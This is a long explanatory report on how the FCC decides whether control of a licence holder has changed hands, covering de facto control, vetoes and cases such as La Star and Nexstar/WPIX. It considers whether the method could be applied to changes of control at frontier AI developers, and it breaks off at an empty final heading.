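# How the FCC reviews changes in who controls a licence holder, and whether the method would suit AI developers

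## Why the FCC must approve a change in who controls a licence holder

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the US agency that regulates communication by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable. A private party generally needs an FCC licence to run a broadcast station, a mobile network or one of the many smaller radio systems that businesses use. Under section 310(d) of the Communications Act of 1934, a new person or company can take control of a company or nonprofit that holds such a licence (a licensee) only after the parties apply to the FCC and the FCC finds that the change serves the public interest. This rule covers purchases of a company's shares, gifts of shares, shifts in working control and some contests over who sits on the board.

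### What a licence gives its holder

Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may use which frequency. The US Congress gave that decision to the federal government. The *United States Radio Act of 1927* provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", and only for limited periods. A broadcasting licence could run for at most three years and any other licence for five. Applicants also had to sign a waiver of any claim to a frequency based on their previous use of it.

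An applicant for a licence had to set out, under oath, its citizenship, its character, its financial and technical qualifications, who owned the proposed station, and what the station was for. The licensing authority could grant the application if it determined that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". If it could not determine this from the written application, it had to hold a hearing. Each licence therefore rested on a judgement about one applicant, and Congress made it a condition of every licence that it not be transferred to anyone else in breach of the Act.

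Many licensees have little to do with the communications business. An FCC (2000) fact sheet for companies that use radio internally lists manufacturers, public utilities, motor carriers, security firms whose guards carry radios, and railroads that operate switches and signals by radio. The FCC wrote it after a run of investigations into such licensees that had changed hands without approval, and it suspected that many of them did not know the rule existed.

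### How shares could carry a licence to a stranger

Suppose the government examines Ms Adams, finds her qualified, and grants a licence to a company she wholly owns. The law forbids the company to pass the licence to anyone else without consent. If that were the only restriction, Mr Brown, who wants the station, could buy her shares instead of applying for the licence and being examined himself. The company would keep its name and licence, and the government's register would show no change, but Mr Brown would run a station on a frequency that nobody had judged him fit to use. Ms Adams would in effect have sold him the government's permission, at a price that reflected its value, even though she never owned the frequency.

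The 1927 Act nearly left that route open. Section 12 required a licensee to get the licensing authority's written consent before transferring or assigning the station licence, the frequencies or the rights that came with them. It did not mention a change in who controlled the company that held the licence. Congress did take shareholders into account for one purpose, barring a firm from holding a licence if foreigners could vote more than one-fifth of its stock.

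The government could still demand further sworn statements from a licensee at any time during the licence, and it could revoke the licence if those statements revealed facts that would have justified refusing it. It could also examine Mr Brown when the licence came up for renewal. But all of these checks came after he had taken over the station, and the government would have known to demand a statement only if somebody had noticed the change. Under a prior-approval rule, Mr Brown has to come forward and show that he qualifies before he has a station to lose.

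Congress made that change in 1934, when it replaced the Federal Radio Commission with the FCC. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1950) described the 1934 Act as largely a re-enactment of the 1927 Act, but noted a few differences, including that the Commission's authority now extended "over stock control as well as licenses". A dissenting judge of the D.C. Circuit (1939), the federal appeals court in Washington, pointed out that the 1927 Act had required only written consent, whereas the 1934 Act required the Commission to secure "full information" and decide that the transfer was in the public interest before consenting.

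### The words of section 310(d)

Under Title 47 of the U.S. Code, no one may transfer, assign or dispose of a station licence, or any rights under it, "voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly, or by transfer of control of any corporation" that holds it, unless the Commission receives an application and finds that "the public interest, convenience, and necessity will be served thereby". The present wording dates mainly from a 1952 amendment. Older cases call the provision section 310(b) because it was subsection (b) until 1974.

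Each part of the phrase closes a way around the rule. "Indirectly" extends it to a buyer who acquires a parent company of the licence holder without buying the licence holder's own shares. "Involuntarily" covers changes that the licence holder did not choose. The words on transfer of control cover Mr Brown's case.

The next sentence of the subsection requires the FCC to handle the application as though the buyer were applying for the licence himself under section 308, the provision on ordinary licence applications. He therefore does not get an easier examination than a new applicant would. He is in a better position in one respect, because the FCC may not consider whether the public would benefit more if the licence went to a third person. The seller picks the buyer, and the FCC can only accept or refuse him.

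The subsection neither defines control nor sets a percentage, although Congress had a model available. In March 1934 the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce held hearings, *Federal Communications Commission* (1934), on a bill that defined a "parent" as anyone who controlled a corporation or its management, "whether by ownership or control of stock, or by interlocking directorates, or otherwise". (Interlocking directorates arise when the same people sit on the boards of several companies.) Owning 15 percent of the stock would have counted as evidence of control unless the holder could show otherwise. The definition was one of the bill's general provisions and was not specific to the licence rules, so it is weak evidence of what Congress meant by control in section 310. It does show that the people who drafted the bill already thought a person could control a company with far less than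 half its shares.

The Act does not define control, so the FCC has had to work out its meaning in rules and decisions. Its rule for satellite licences, one of the plainest, requires an application for any transaction that changes "the party controlling the affairs of the licensee", and separately for any change in a controlling ownership interest. Section 214 of the Act sets a parallel requirement for telephone companies and other carriers. The FCC's *Applications for Transfer of Control in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2009) describes this review as an examination of the proposed deal's effect on the public interest.

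### The basic terms

The FCC uses one set of terms for what changes hands (the licence itself or the company that holds it) and another for the kind of power a person has over the company.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The licence itself passes to a different legal entity | Company A sells its station and licence to Company B, and A's owners hold 0 percent of B |
| Transfer of control | The licence stays where it is, and control of the licensee changes | Company B buys 90 percent of the voting stock of Company A, which keeps the licence |
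| De jure control | Control by legal right, normally more than 50 percent of the votes | One shareholder has 51 percent of the votes |
| De facto control | Actual working control, whatever the share of votes | A partner with 30 percent runs the business because the partnership agreement gives him the deciding voice |
| Negative control | The power to block decisions without the power to make them | Two shareholders have 50 percent each, so either can stop a resolution and neither can pass one alone |

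De jure control is mostly a matter of counting voting shares. Shareholders who vote together count together, so three holders of 20 percent who act as one group have 60 percent and control the company. The rule is less clear for a holder of exactly half. The FCC's 1998 order on wireless carriers, *Federal Communications Bar Association's Petition for Forbearance from Section 310(d)*, put de jure control at "fifty percent or more" of the voting shares, but the earlier decisions cited in its footnotes put it at a majority, or at more than fifty percent. The difference matters because a holder of 51 percent can elect directors and pass ordinary resolutions over everyone else's objection, while a holder of 50 percent can only produce a deadlock.

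Under the FCC's rule for wireless licences, *Assignment of authorization or transfer of control, notification of consummation* (2017), a move from less than 50 percent ownership to 50 percent or more is always a transfer of control. An investor who goes from 49 to 50 percent therefore needs approval, even though the extra point gives her no power to run the company and only prevents others from outvoting her. Below 50 percent, the FCC decides case by case.

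The FCC judges de facto control case by case because no single number establishes it. The partner in the table follows an example in the FCC's fact sheet, where a general partner owns less than half of a partnership but controls it under the partnership agreement. If he sells his interest, control changes hands, and the parties need approval just as they would for the sale of 90 percent of a corporation. The 1998 order describes de facto control as the power to control or dominate the licensee's management, and it treats the size of a person's holding as relevant but not decisive. Who appoints the board and who can dismiss the senior executives also matter.

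### Two levels of review

Applications for a substantial change in a broadcaster's ownership or control use the long form (Form 315 for a transfer of control, Form 314 for an assignment). The FCC then gives public notice, waits at least 30 days and accepts petitions to deny, which are formal objections from interested parties that can lead to a hearing. Applications for a pro forma change, which alters the form of ownership but leaves ultimate control substantially the same, use the short form (Form 316) and involve no 30-day wait or petitions to deny.

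The paperwork differs for other services, but the FCC makes the same division in all of them. In the 1998 order, it explained that a pro forma application needs no further review of the public interest because the person who keeps ultimate control has already passed one, either when the licence was first granted or at an earlier transfer. The approval is therefore a way to review whoever controls the licensee. If a man moves his shares into a trust and serves as its trustee, the legal owner of the shares changes, but the FCC has nobody new to review.

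At both levels, the FCC must usually approve a change before it happens. Filing an application is not enough, nor is telling the agency about a new name or address after the deal has closed. Under the rule for broadcast licences, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the parties should apply at least 45 days before they plan to complete the change. The main exception comes from the 1998 order, which let wireless telecommunications carriers make most pro forma changes first and report them later.

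### Control that moves without a sale

The FCC must approve a change of control even when the person taking over pays nothing. In March 1944, NAB Reports (1944), the bulletin of the National Association of Broadcasters, recorded that the FCC had consented to J. C. Liner Jr. giving up control of the company that held the licence for KMLB, a station in Monroe, Louisiana. He transferred 498 shares to his sister, Melba Liner Gaston, who paid nothing for them. The FCC still had to approve the transfer because a different person would now decide how the station operated.

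Control can also pass to new people without any shares changing hands. In a proxy contest, for example, a group of shareholders collects other shareholders' votes to replace the directors. In 1998, the FCC restated its position that a contest for broad changes in a board may transfer control of the licensee. When a committee of shareholders sought to replace the board of the broadcaster Storer Communications in the 1980s, the FCC reviewed the committee's plans under a modified version of its short form, and a federal appeals court upheld that choice. When the FCC relaxed its procedures for wireless carriers in 1998, it kept the existing ones for changes of management through proxies.

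Control of a frontier AI developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can pass to new people when a board replaces its members, when an investor or a trust gains the right to appoint directors, or when a chief executive gradually takes over decisions that the board used to make. A regulator that watched only for the sale of a majority of the shares would miss all of these events. The FCC has spent decades deciding when such events amount to a change of control and how closely to review each, which is the reason to study its method for AI developers. Its authority depends on a licence, however, and section 310(d) applies to an AI developer only if it happens to hold one, perhaps for its security guards' radios. Any similar rule for AI would need a different starting point, because the government has not examined and chosen the people who run these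 companies.

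## How the FCC decides who is actually in control

A company's share register shows who has de jure control but not who runs the company, so the FCC has had to develop ways of finding out. The FCC asks different questions about wireless and broadcast licensees, but it reads the statute the same way for both.

### Control as a question of fact

In *Lorain Journal Co. v. FCC* (1965), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's view that "control" in section 310(d) includes de facto (actual) as well as de jure (legal) control. The FCC summarised the holding that way in *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003), its order on leasing frequencies. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1966. Owning only a minority of the shares is therefore no defence for someone who takes over a station.

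The ruling does not settle how to prove de facto control. In *La Star Cellular Telephone Company* (1992), a dispute over a mobile phone system in Louisiana, the FCC called the issue of control "essentially factual". It examines the formal legal position, then any special circumstances suggesting that a party with a minority interest is really in charge. It also considers whether someone has shown the power to dominate the management of the company's affairs, an idea it traced to a 1951 decision.

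Because control is a question of fact, the FCC gives little weight to a party's own account of who is in control unless evidence supports it. Where there is real doubt, the FCC wants records of what people did, and will not accept an unsupported claim that the majority owner makes the decisions or a promise that she will make them later.

### The six Intermountain factors

For many wireless licences, the FCC sorts those facts under six headings from a 1963 decision, *Intermountain Microwave*. Suppose Ms Adams from the earlier example keeps all the shares in her company but hires Mr Brown's firm to manage its radio system. She has 100 percent of the votes, so she clearly has de jure control. To decide who has de facto control, the FCC would look at her company under each of the six headings below. The evidence listed under each heading is the kind that would help the FCC decide.

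1. Does the licensee have unfettered use of all the station's facilities and equipment? Ownership papers and site leases bear on this, and so does physical access. If Ms Adams needs Mr Brown's permission to enter the transmitter site, her use of it is not unfettered.
2. Does the licensee control daily operations? Work orders, customer contracts and the testimony of employees show who decides what happens on an ordinary day.
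3. Does the licensee determine and carry out policy decisions? The FCC counts the preparation and filing of applications with the agency under this heading. Minutes of meetings help, as do letters to lawyers and engineers, because they show whose instructions the advisers followed.
4. Is the licensee in charge of hiring, supervising and dismissing the people who operate the facilities? The payroll shows who pays them. The FCC also needs to know who gives them orders and who can dismiss them.
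5. Is the licensee in charge of paying the financial obligations, including operating expenses? Bank accounts, cheques, loan agreements and guarantees are the obvious evidence.
6. Does the licensee receive the money and profits from the operation? If Mr Brown works for a fixed fee, the gains and losses stay with Ms Adams. If he keeps the revenue and pays her a fixed fee, they have swapped positions.

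The FCC judges the totality of the circumstances rather than adding up the answers, so a licensee can give a bad answer under one heading and still be in control. Some headings also overlap, since whoever pays the bills usually influences policy. In *La Star* the FCC described control of finances as a "powerful and effective method of control of any business".

Hiring a manager does not by itself transfer control. In *Southwest Texas Public Broadcasting Council* (1981), the FCC accepted that a licensee may delegate its day-to-day operations if it keeps the right to set basic policies. The licensee, a public broadcaster, could prove it had kept that right because its minutes recorded the board formally adopting operating policies, and the manager had promptly carried them out.

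### La Star: a majority owner who did nothing

The FCC had reserved one block of cellular frequencies in the New Orleans area for telephone companies already present there. La Star, a joint venture, applied to use the block in St. Tammany Parish. SJI Cellular owned 51 percent of the venture and was eligible because its parent owned a local telephone company. A company called Star owned the other 49 percent and was not eligible. La Star's application was therefore valid only if SJI controlled the venture. The case concerned an application for a licence rather than a transfer, but the FCC had to answer the same question about who was in control.

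On paper, SJI had more power than Star because it could name three of the five members of the management committee. The agreement required an 80 percent vote for 13 kinds of decision, which in effect gave Star a veto over them, but SJI's majority could decide the rest.

The FCC looked at who had prepared the application. William Erdman, a principal of the cellular company Maxcell, which had invested in Star, supplied the joint venture agreement. A lawyer advised SJI's president, John Brady, to ask for changes to the 80 percent rule, and Erdman refused to make them. Erdman chose La Star's attorney and obtained the bank commitment. That attorney hired the consultants who studied demand, and a Maxcell engineer did the engineering work. Brady testified that he had given Erdman and the attorney unlimited authority.

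In July 1987 United States Cellular Company (USCC) bought the 49 percent interest for $327,000 and took over Maxcell's role. USCC paid La Star's expenses and kept its financial records in Chicago. USCC's staff drew up the budget and worked out the proposed prices from data on its other systems, and its officers signed documents for the cell sites in USCC's name. When the tax authorities asked SJI about a missing return for 1988, SJI passed the inquiry to USCC. SJI asked USCC for an accounting more than once but did not get one, although the agreement provided for an annual audit. The management committee was supposed to meet every quarter but met only once while USCC owned its interest.

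La Star argued that SJI had delegated routine work to USCC, just as the public broadcaster had delegated its operations. The FCC replied that La Star had no minutes or other records of SJI setting any policy for USCC to follow. Brady said he had directed the preparation of a 1987 amendment to the application, but USCC's president testified that he had not discussed the amendment with Brady. At the hearing, Brady did not know who had calculated La Star's proposed prices.

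The companies also pointed out that USCC had never used its veto or threatened to withhold money. The FCC answered that SJI had been so passive that USCC had no need to coerce it. The FCC also did not accept that SJI would take charge once the system was running. SJI had filed its own application for a licence in another part of Louisiana, with different lawyers and a different bank, so it knew how to run one. The FCC saw a possible motive too, since SJI could "lend" its eligibility to a partner that had none. After the FCC formally raised the question of control in 1990, SJI began to keep the books and share the costs. The FCC gave these changes no significant weight because the parties had made them under scrutiny, years after filing the application.

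The FCC dismissed La Star's application and granted its competitor's. It explained in a footnote that the 1963 Intermountain factors were less relevant here than in other cases, because they describe an operating system and La Star had not built one. It looked instead at who ran and paid for the application, which was La Star's only business. The adjustment was sensible, but the parties could not have learned from the Intermountain factors which questions would decide the case.

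The wider dispute continued into 1994, when a case by USCC's parent, Telephone and Data Systems, against the FCC reached the D.C. Circuit and the FCC issued another La Star decision. The 1992 decision is therefore better evidence of how the FCC reasons about control than of how the litigation ended.

### Why the FCC dropped the six factors for leases

By 2000 the 1963 Intermountain factors were getting in the way of spectrum leasing, which the FCC wanted to encourage. Many licensees had frequencies they did not use, and other companies wanted to rent them and build their own networks. Under the Intermountain factors, such a tenant looks like the controlling party almost by definition, because it owns the equipment, employs the staff, pays the bills and keeps the profits. The FCC thought many leases would probably count as transfers of control, which would each need approval.

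In its 2003 order the FCC replaced its 1963 test of control for leases of wireless frequencies but kept it everywhere else. It argued that section 310(d) does not require a test based on who runs the facilities. In 1963 it was hard to imagine separating the use of a licence from the business and equipment around it, but by 2003 companies could divide frequencies by place, bandwidth and time and share them among several networks. Every party that commented on the old test asked the FCC to replace it.

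Under the new standard a licensee may lease out frequencies without prior approval if it acts as a "spectrum manager". It must notify the FCC of the lease and then:

- keep reasonable operational oversight, with actual working knowledge of the tenant's activities and facilities so far as they affect compliance with the rules;
- coordinate the use of frequencies and resolve interference with other users;
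- keep the right to inspect the tenant's operations and to end the lease if the tenant breaks the rules;
- make the filings with the FCC that relate directly to the leased frequencies.

The licensee may use lawyers and engineers as its agents, but it cannot delegate its core responsibilities to the tenant. If the tenant refuses to stop causing interference, the licensee must use every legal means to end the interference. A licensee that does not want these duties can choose a different kind of lease. According to the FCC's (2003) summary in the Federal Register, that lease gives the tenant de facto control for its term, makes the tenant directly responsible for compliance, and goes through a streamlined approval.

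When it made this change, the FCC acknowledged that paying for a station, employing its staff and receiving its profits are not rights under the licence. Its older test, from 1963, had presumed that someone who took over those activities had also taken over part of the licence, and it dropped that presumption for leases. The FCC's best example was an ordinary mobile phone customer, who transmits on the company's licensed frequencies every day, unsupervised, and may have an enforceable contract to go on doing so. This does not count as transferring the licence to her, because the company keeps enough control over how she uses the frequencies.

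If that is right, daily operations are only evidence of control, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the licence is meant to secure. The FCC said as much when it wrote that a test must at least focus on the kind of control a licensee needs to meet the public interest requirements critical to its service. For leased mobile frequencies, those requirements mainly concern interference, safety and eligibility, which the licensee can look after without knowing how much profit the lessee makes.

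Companies disagreed about how far the FCC should relax its standard. Cingular Wireless argued that the standard as first proposed was closer to a test of legal control than of de facto control. Winstar wanted the FCC to treat a licensee as in control for as long as it legally owned the licence, which would have removed the factual inquiry. Cingular had a point, because rights to inspect and terminate are formal powers, and SJI's experience shows how little such powers can amount to in practice. The final order partly meets the objection by requiring actual oversight, and by treating a lease as an unauthorised transfer if the parties do not follow the standard in fact, so someone must still check what the licensee does in each case.

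### Who sets programming, personnel and finances

Broadcast licences raise a different concern about who decides what the public sees and hears. The FCC noted in 2003 that, in broadcasting, a non-licensee who makes the final programming decisions raises a serious question of control, while programming has hardly mattered in its wireless decisions. For a radio or television station, the FCC asks who sets the policies on programming, personnel and finances. Like a wireless licensee, the station's owner may delegate daily work in all three areas if it continues to set the policies.

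The FCC applied this test to three Honolulu television stations in *KHNL/KGMB License Subsidiary, LLC* (2018). Raycom owned two, and a smaller company, HITV, owned the third, KFVE. In 2009 the companies exchanged network affiliations and other assets and agreed to share services. A local group, Media Council Hawai'i, complained that HITV now had two employees and no studio, leased staff from Raycom to help sell its advertising, and aired news that Raycom produced. The group argued that Raycom had taken de facto control of KFVE without approval.

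The FCC disagreed, relying on both the contracts and what HITV had done. Raycom supplied about 6.5 percent of KFVE's weekly programming. HITV's general manager scheduled the programmes and wrote two editorials a week, which only KFVE aired, and HITV had used its right to reject local news programming. The leased sales staff reported only to HITV, which kept its own bank accounts and administered its own payroll. Media Council had no evidence that Raycom set budgets or controlled the accounts.

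HITV, like SJI, relied heavily on a larger partner, but it could cite occasions when it had rejected the partner's product. The FCC had several years of operation to examine, and it stressed that this was different from judging an agreement the parties had not yet carried out.

Media Council also argued that HITV kept too small a share of the station's revenue to have a reason to care about its programmes. The FCC replied that it had never set a minimum share, and that any such formula would be inconsistent with its practice of looking at all the circumstances. It overruled its staff's 2011 decision to the extent that the decision could be read as making the licensee's economic incentive a test of de facto control.

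### Nexstar, Mission and WPIX

A little over five years after the Honolulu ruling, the FCC provisionally reached the opposite conclusion about a station in New York. Mission Broadcasting had bought WPIX from Scripps in 2020 with the FCC's approval, and Nexstar, one of the largest owners of US television stations, ran it under contract. The trade press calls a company like Mission a "sidecar" because it holds the licence for a station that a larger broadcaster operates. On 21 March 2024, according to a later ruling (FCC, 2024), the FCC issued a notice of apparent liability against both companies. Such a notice sets out an alleged violation and proposes a fine, and the company can reply before the FCC decides.

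The FCC concluded that Nexstar controlled WPIX without approval, mainly because Nexstar programmed the station and collected its advertising and distribution revenue, according to Media Confidential (2024), which drew on a NextTV report. The Commission relied on the parties' actions "before, during and after" the purchase, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Nexstar To ‘Vigorously’ Dispute FCC Ownership Violation Claim*. Nexstar had also guaranteed Mission's senior debt. The guarantee led the FCC to count WPIX as one of Nexstar's stations under its ownership limits, the law firm Lerman Senter explained in *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture* (2024). That put Nexstar over the national cap, which barred a company from owning stations that together reached more than 39 percent of the television audience.

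The FCC proposed fines totalling $1,837,185. Nexstar and Mission each faced $612,395 for the unapproved transfer, and Nexstar faced another $612,395 for exceeding the cap. Mission would also have to sell WPIX within a year. TV Tech's *FCC Fines Nexstar, Mission Broadcasting for Station Ownership Violations in WPIX Investigation* reported that the buyer could be an independent company, or Nexstar itself if it sold enough other stations to come under the cap.

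Nexstar's main defence was that the FCC had already looked at the arrangement. The 2020 application had included the terms of its agreement with Mission. Communications Daily's *Nexstar* (2024) reported that, in its reply, Nexstar called the notice an illegal attempt to overturn the approval of that application and change the rules without warning. The Desk quoted Nexstar's complaint that the Commission had "abruptly changed its mind" after the parties had relied on the approval for more than three years.

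The strength of this defence depends on whether the problem lies in the terms the FCC approved or in how the parties behaved afterwards. The FCC can approve an agreement and later find that the parties did not follow it, a distinction it drew in the Honolulu case. But if the terms it approved in 2020 gave Nexstar the programming and the revenue, Nexstar has a fair complaint. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, wrote in a concurring statement reported by The Desk that Nexstar "may be exercising too much control over WPIX", but he warned against undermining reasonable reliance on earlier FCC decisions.

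No final order imposing or cancelling the fines had come to light by early October 2026. Nexstar later agreed to pay $80,500 in a settlement, but TV Tech's *FCC Fines Nexstar $80.5K to Settle Disputes* describes a deal over children's advertising, political advertising files and construction permits, and does not mention WPIX. In *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026), the FCC's Media Bureau waived the cap so that Nexstar could buy another large station group. In August 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 to repeal the cap, as Engadget's *The FCC just shredded local TV station ownership rules, despite questionable legality* reported. Repeal weakens the policy case for the fine over the cap, but the charge of an unapproved transfer rests on section 310(d), which the FCC cannot repeal.

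### A test that is hard to evade and hard to predict

The main strength of the FCC's approach is that a company cannot pass the test with paperwork alone. SJI had a majority of the ownership and of the committee seats, so a test that looked only at those would have let USCC into a market that the rules closed to it. Fixed numbers would invite the same kind of evasion. If the FCC required a licensee to keep 30 percent of its station's revenue, sidecar contracts would give the licensee 30 percent, and the larger broadcaster would seek control by other means.

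This approach leaves companies uncertain about how the FCC would treat their own arrangements. The different treatment of KFVE and WPIX makes sense in hindsight, since Raycom supplied a small part of KFVE's programming while Nexstar ran WPIX's schedule and took its revenue, but the two cases give little help to a company somewhere between them. A programming agreement covering more than 15 percent of a station's weekly airtime can count towards ownership limits, but the FCC treats that as a sign of potential influence and not necessarily of control. The FCC described the WPIX notice as "limited to the facts before us", and the communications lawyer Charles Naftalin told Communications Daily that any broadcaster with a sidecar would be saying "uh oh" (*Nexstar, Mission $1.8 Million NAL Creates Uncertainty for Other Broadcasters*, 2024).

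The FCC can also take years to address who is in control. The Honolulu companies made their deal in 2009, but the Commission itself did not rule on it until December 2018. La Star applied in 1983, and the FCC first formally questioned who controlled it in 1990. Approval in advance would help if parties could rely on it, so the issue of reliance in the WPIX case matters beyond the fines.

The leasing standard is easier to plan around, because the FCC lists duties that a licensee can write into a contract and then perform. The FCC could list these duties only after deciding which kind of control mattered for that service. It acknowledged in 2003 that, until it did so, companies willing to lease out their unused frequencies may have held back because a lease might turn out to be an unauthorised transfer and they could lose the licence.

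## Blocking power: what the FCC calls negative control

A shareholder with half the votes has negative control, because nobody can pass a resolution without her. A shareholder with far fewer votes can have similar power over particular decisions if the company's agreements require her consent. The 80 percent rule in La Star, for example, required the consent of the partner with 49 percent.

A veto over a decision lets its holder direct a company that cannot function without that decision. Suppose Ms Adams and Mr Brown each own half of a station that can spend money only under a budget they both approve. If Mr Brown wants a cheaper news service, he can refuse every budget that pays for the present one until Ms Adams gives way. She can hold out too, so the owner who can better withstand a stoppage will usually get more of what they want. After a few disputes she will probably draft budgets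 he will accept, and he may never need to refuse one again. An unused veto is therefore weak evidence that its holder has no influence.

A veto matters less when the company can carry on without the decision. If Mr Brown blocks a merger, the station stays on the air with the same staff and programmes. If he blocks a manager's dismissal, the effect depends on who chose the manager, because a deadlock keeps the manager in the job.

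### Protecting an investment and running a business

Minority investors have good reasons to ask for some vetoes. If Mr Brown pays $3 million for 30 percent of Ms Adams's company, she could use her majority to issue herself cheap new shares, which would shrink his stake. She could also sell the company to a relative at a low price, or dissolve it at a bad moment. A veto over new shares, a sale or dissolution protects the value of his investment. These decisions come up rarely, so she can run the station for years without needing his consent.

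Budgets, senior appointments and supply contracts come up all the time, so an owner who needs an investor's consent for them has to take account of his views regularly, which gives him a part in running the business. A veto over the same subject can either protect his investment or give him that role, depending on the amount. A veto over borrowing more than $10 million protects an investor in a small station from a ruinous loan, while a veto over borrowing more than $10,000 gives him a say in ordinary repairs.

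### Two vetoes in Atlantic City

Circuit Judge Sentelle (1994), in *Telephone and Data Systems, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, described a dispute between two companies that each held a veto over the same licensee. In 1986 Ellis Thompson entered an FCC lottery for a mobile phone licence in Atlantic City, New Jersey, which he went on to win. Before the draw, he and about a hundred other applicants had agreed that the winner would take 50.01 percent of the licensee and the losers would share the rest. Selling control of the licensee would need a two-thirds vote.

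He then gave Telephone and Data Systems (TDS), the parent of USCC, an option to buy his interest once the network was complete. Under paragraph 16 of their agreement, he needed TDS's consent for any contract for goods or services worth $50,000 or more, though TDS could not withhold consent unreasonably. Each such contract also had to let TDS cancel it on 60 days' notice after exercising the option.

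Another cellular company, Amcell, bought 36.01 percent of the licensee from the minority owners. If votes followed ownership, Thompson and the other owners together had 63.99 percent of the vote, short of two-thirds. Amcell alone could therefore block a sale to TDS, and in 1987 it told TDS that the sale would need its consent.

Thompson next hired Amcell to build the system and run it for at least ten years. TDS refused its consent under paragraph 16, but he signed the contract anyway. He also gave Amcell an option to buy his interest if TDS did not or could not exercise its own option. Amcell promised to indemnify him if the FCC rejected his application because of the management contract. Neither disclosed the option or the indemnity to the FCC. Amcell's veto made its option much more valuable, because Amcell could block a sale to TDS.

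Each company asked the FCC to strike out the other's veto as an unlawful transfer of control. In 1988 FCC staff required the removal of paragraph 16 as a condition of Thompson's permit but left the two-thirds rule in place. The Common Carrier Bureau upheld both decisions in 1989, reasoning that paragraph 16 interfered with Thompson's ability to conduct his business, while the two-thirds rule limited only his right to sell it. The commissioners upheld them in 1992.

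TDS could have described paragraph 16 as an investor protection too, since it planned to buy the system and presumably did not want to inherit a ten-year contract with a rival. But the FCC looked at how the clause affected Thompson. A company about to build a mobile network would probably make many purchases above $50,000, so TDS would have had a say in much of the work. When TDS sued Amcell for interfering with its contract with Thompson, the courts dismissed that part of the case because the FCC had already removed paragraph 16.

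Late in the proceedings, TDS told the FCC about the undisclosed option and indemnity. It argued that these, together with the management contract, showed that Amcell had de facto control. The commissioners applied the Intermountain factors, decided that Thompson was still in control, and dismissed TDS's request for an investigation as moot.

The court found that the FCC had not applied its own test of actual control. Thompson lived across the country in Washington State and had sworn that he was not actively involved in daily management. Amcell had "sole control" over the defence of any lawsuit against him that arose from their relationship. The FCC had relied on his visits, his quarterly meetings with Amcell, his approval of the budget and his right to dismiss Amcell for cause. Yet in 1991 it had found that another lottery winner, Brian O'Neill, lost control of his system under a similar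 contract, although he too had kept formal rights of supervision. Sentelle wrote that the FCC had changed its test into one of "control in principle" without adequate explanation.

The court vacated the whole order and sent the case back, so it never decided whether either veto was lawful. The judgment is strong authority against accepting a licensee's rights on paper as proof of control. On investor protections, the case offers only the Bureau's reasoning from the vacated order, though FCC staff later made much the same distinction in another case.

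### How FCC staff sorted the terms of a joint venture

The FCC's *In re Application of ClearComm, L.P* (2001) concerned two mobile licences for Puerto Rico from a block reserved for smaller companies. To qualify, a company had to have revenues below $125 million in each of the past two years and assets below $500 million. Both limits included the revenues and assets of anyone who controlled the company. ClearComm, which held the licences, wanted a loan from Telefonica Larga Distancia de Puerto Rico (TLD), a telephone company too large to qualify. To meet the terms of the loan, ClearComm moved the licences to a new, wholly owned subsidiary, NewComm.

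FCC staff approved the move as a pro forma change in February 1999. Another company, Centennial, objected after news reports that TLD had announced a "50-50 joint venture arrangement". TLD had lent NewComm $19.6 million, which it could convert into just under 49.9 percent of the equity and 25 percent of the votes. It also managed NewComm's business under contract. ClearComm appointed four of NewComm's five directors, and Centennial conceded that ClearComm had legal control, so the dispute was mostly about what the contracts allowed TLD to do.

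To show that it had kept control, ClearComm had to appoint more than half the board, have the power to appoint and dismiss senior executives, and play an integral part in major management decisions. TLD was a manager as well as an investor, so the staff also applied the Intermountain factors. The staff warned that an investor's protections and its powers as manager could together give it control even if neither did alone.

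The staff asked for documents and questioned several of the terms. In June 2001 the companies amended their agreements.

| Subject | Original terms | Amended terms |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing, rights over assets and capital spending | Caps on what NewComm could do | Higher caps |
| Annual business plan, including the budget | TLD drafted the plan, and the board could change it only for "commercially reasonable reasons" | The board could change the plan freely, and TLD had to follow it unless the board agreed otherwise in writing |
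| Senior staff | TLD drew up the organisation chart and proposed candidates | The board had full discretion over the chart and over key appointments |
| TLD's future stake | TLD could go from 49.9 to 50.1 percent when the small-company restrictions ended, unless ClearComm bought it out | No such option; TLD could hold at most 25 percent of the votes and 49.9 percent of the equity while the restrictions lasted |

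The caps on borrowing and spending stayed but were raised, which the staff noted gave NewComm more authority over its own finances. The limit on changing the annual plan had to be removed because the staff thought it made ClearComm's ultimate control uncertain. TLD had called the limit routine, and ClearComm had said it applied only to plans the board had already approved. Under such a clause, a board that wanted to spend more on coverage in a poor district might have had to persuade TLD that its reason was commercial.

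The FCC staff also considered how the companies had behaved. TLD's general manager in Puerto Rico had been NewComm's president until the board replaced him with a principal of ClearComm. According to TLD, he objected. The staff found that ClearComm had kept de facto control, but observed that its past conduct did not guarantee its future conduct. They therefore made the amended contracts a condition of the licences, and also required that current and former officers and directors of TLD not make up a majority of NewComm's officers.

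Centennial had complained that the management contract contained no clause reserving ultimate control to the board. The staff replied that such a clause would not override others that gave the manager authority over core matters. They cared more about the procedures a board uses to limit its manager, and cited two earlier cases. One was Thompson's, which had gone to an administrative law judge after the D.C. Circuit sent it back. The judge found that Thompson's company could object to individual lines in Amcell's budgets and that it required Amcell to submit every contract for approval. The FCC treated Thompson's veto over Amcell's contracts as evidence of his control, and TDS's veto over contracts as a threat to it. In the other case, Baker Creek, the manager had followed a business plan that it had itself authorised.

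TLD's option raised a separate problem because the eligibility rules counted options as if their holders had already used them. ClearComm argued that it could stop TLD from reaching 50.1 percent by buying TLD out first. The staff answered that the option still counted if ClearComm had to act to prevent its use. ClearComm would have had to find the money to buy out a much larger partner or lose its majority. This part of the ruling depends on the special rules for smaller companies, so it does not show that an unused option transfers control of an ordinary licensee.

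The staff let the companies correct their agreements because they found no sign of bad faith, and they limited the decision to its facts. As a staff ruling, it carries less weight than a decision by the commissioners would.

### Vetoes combined with loans and buy-outs

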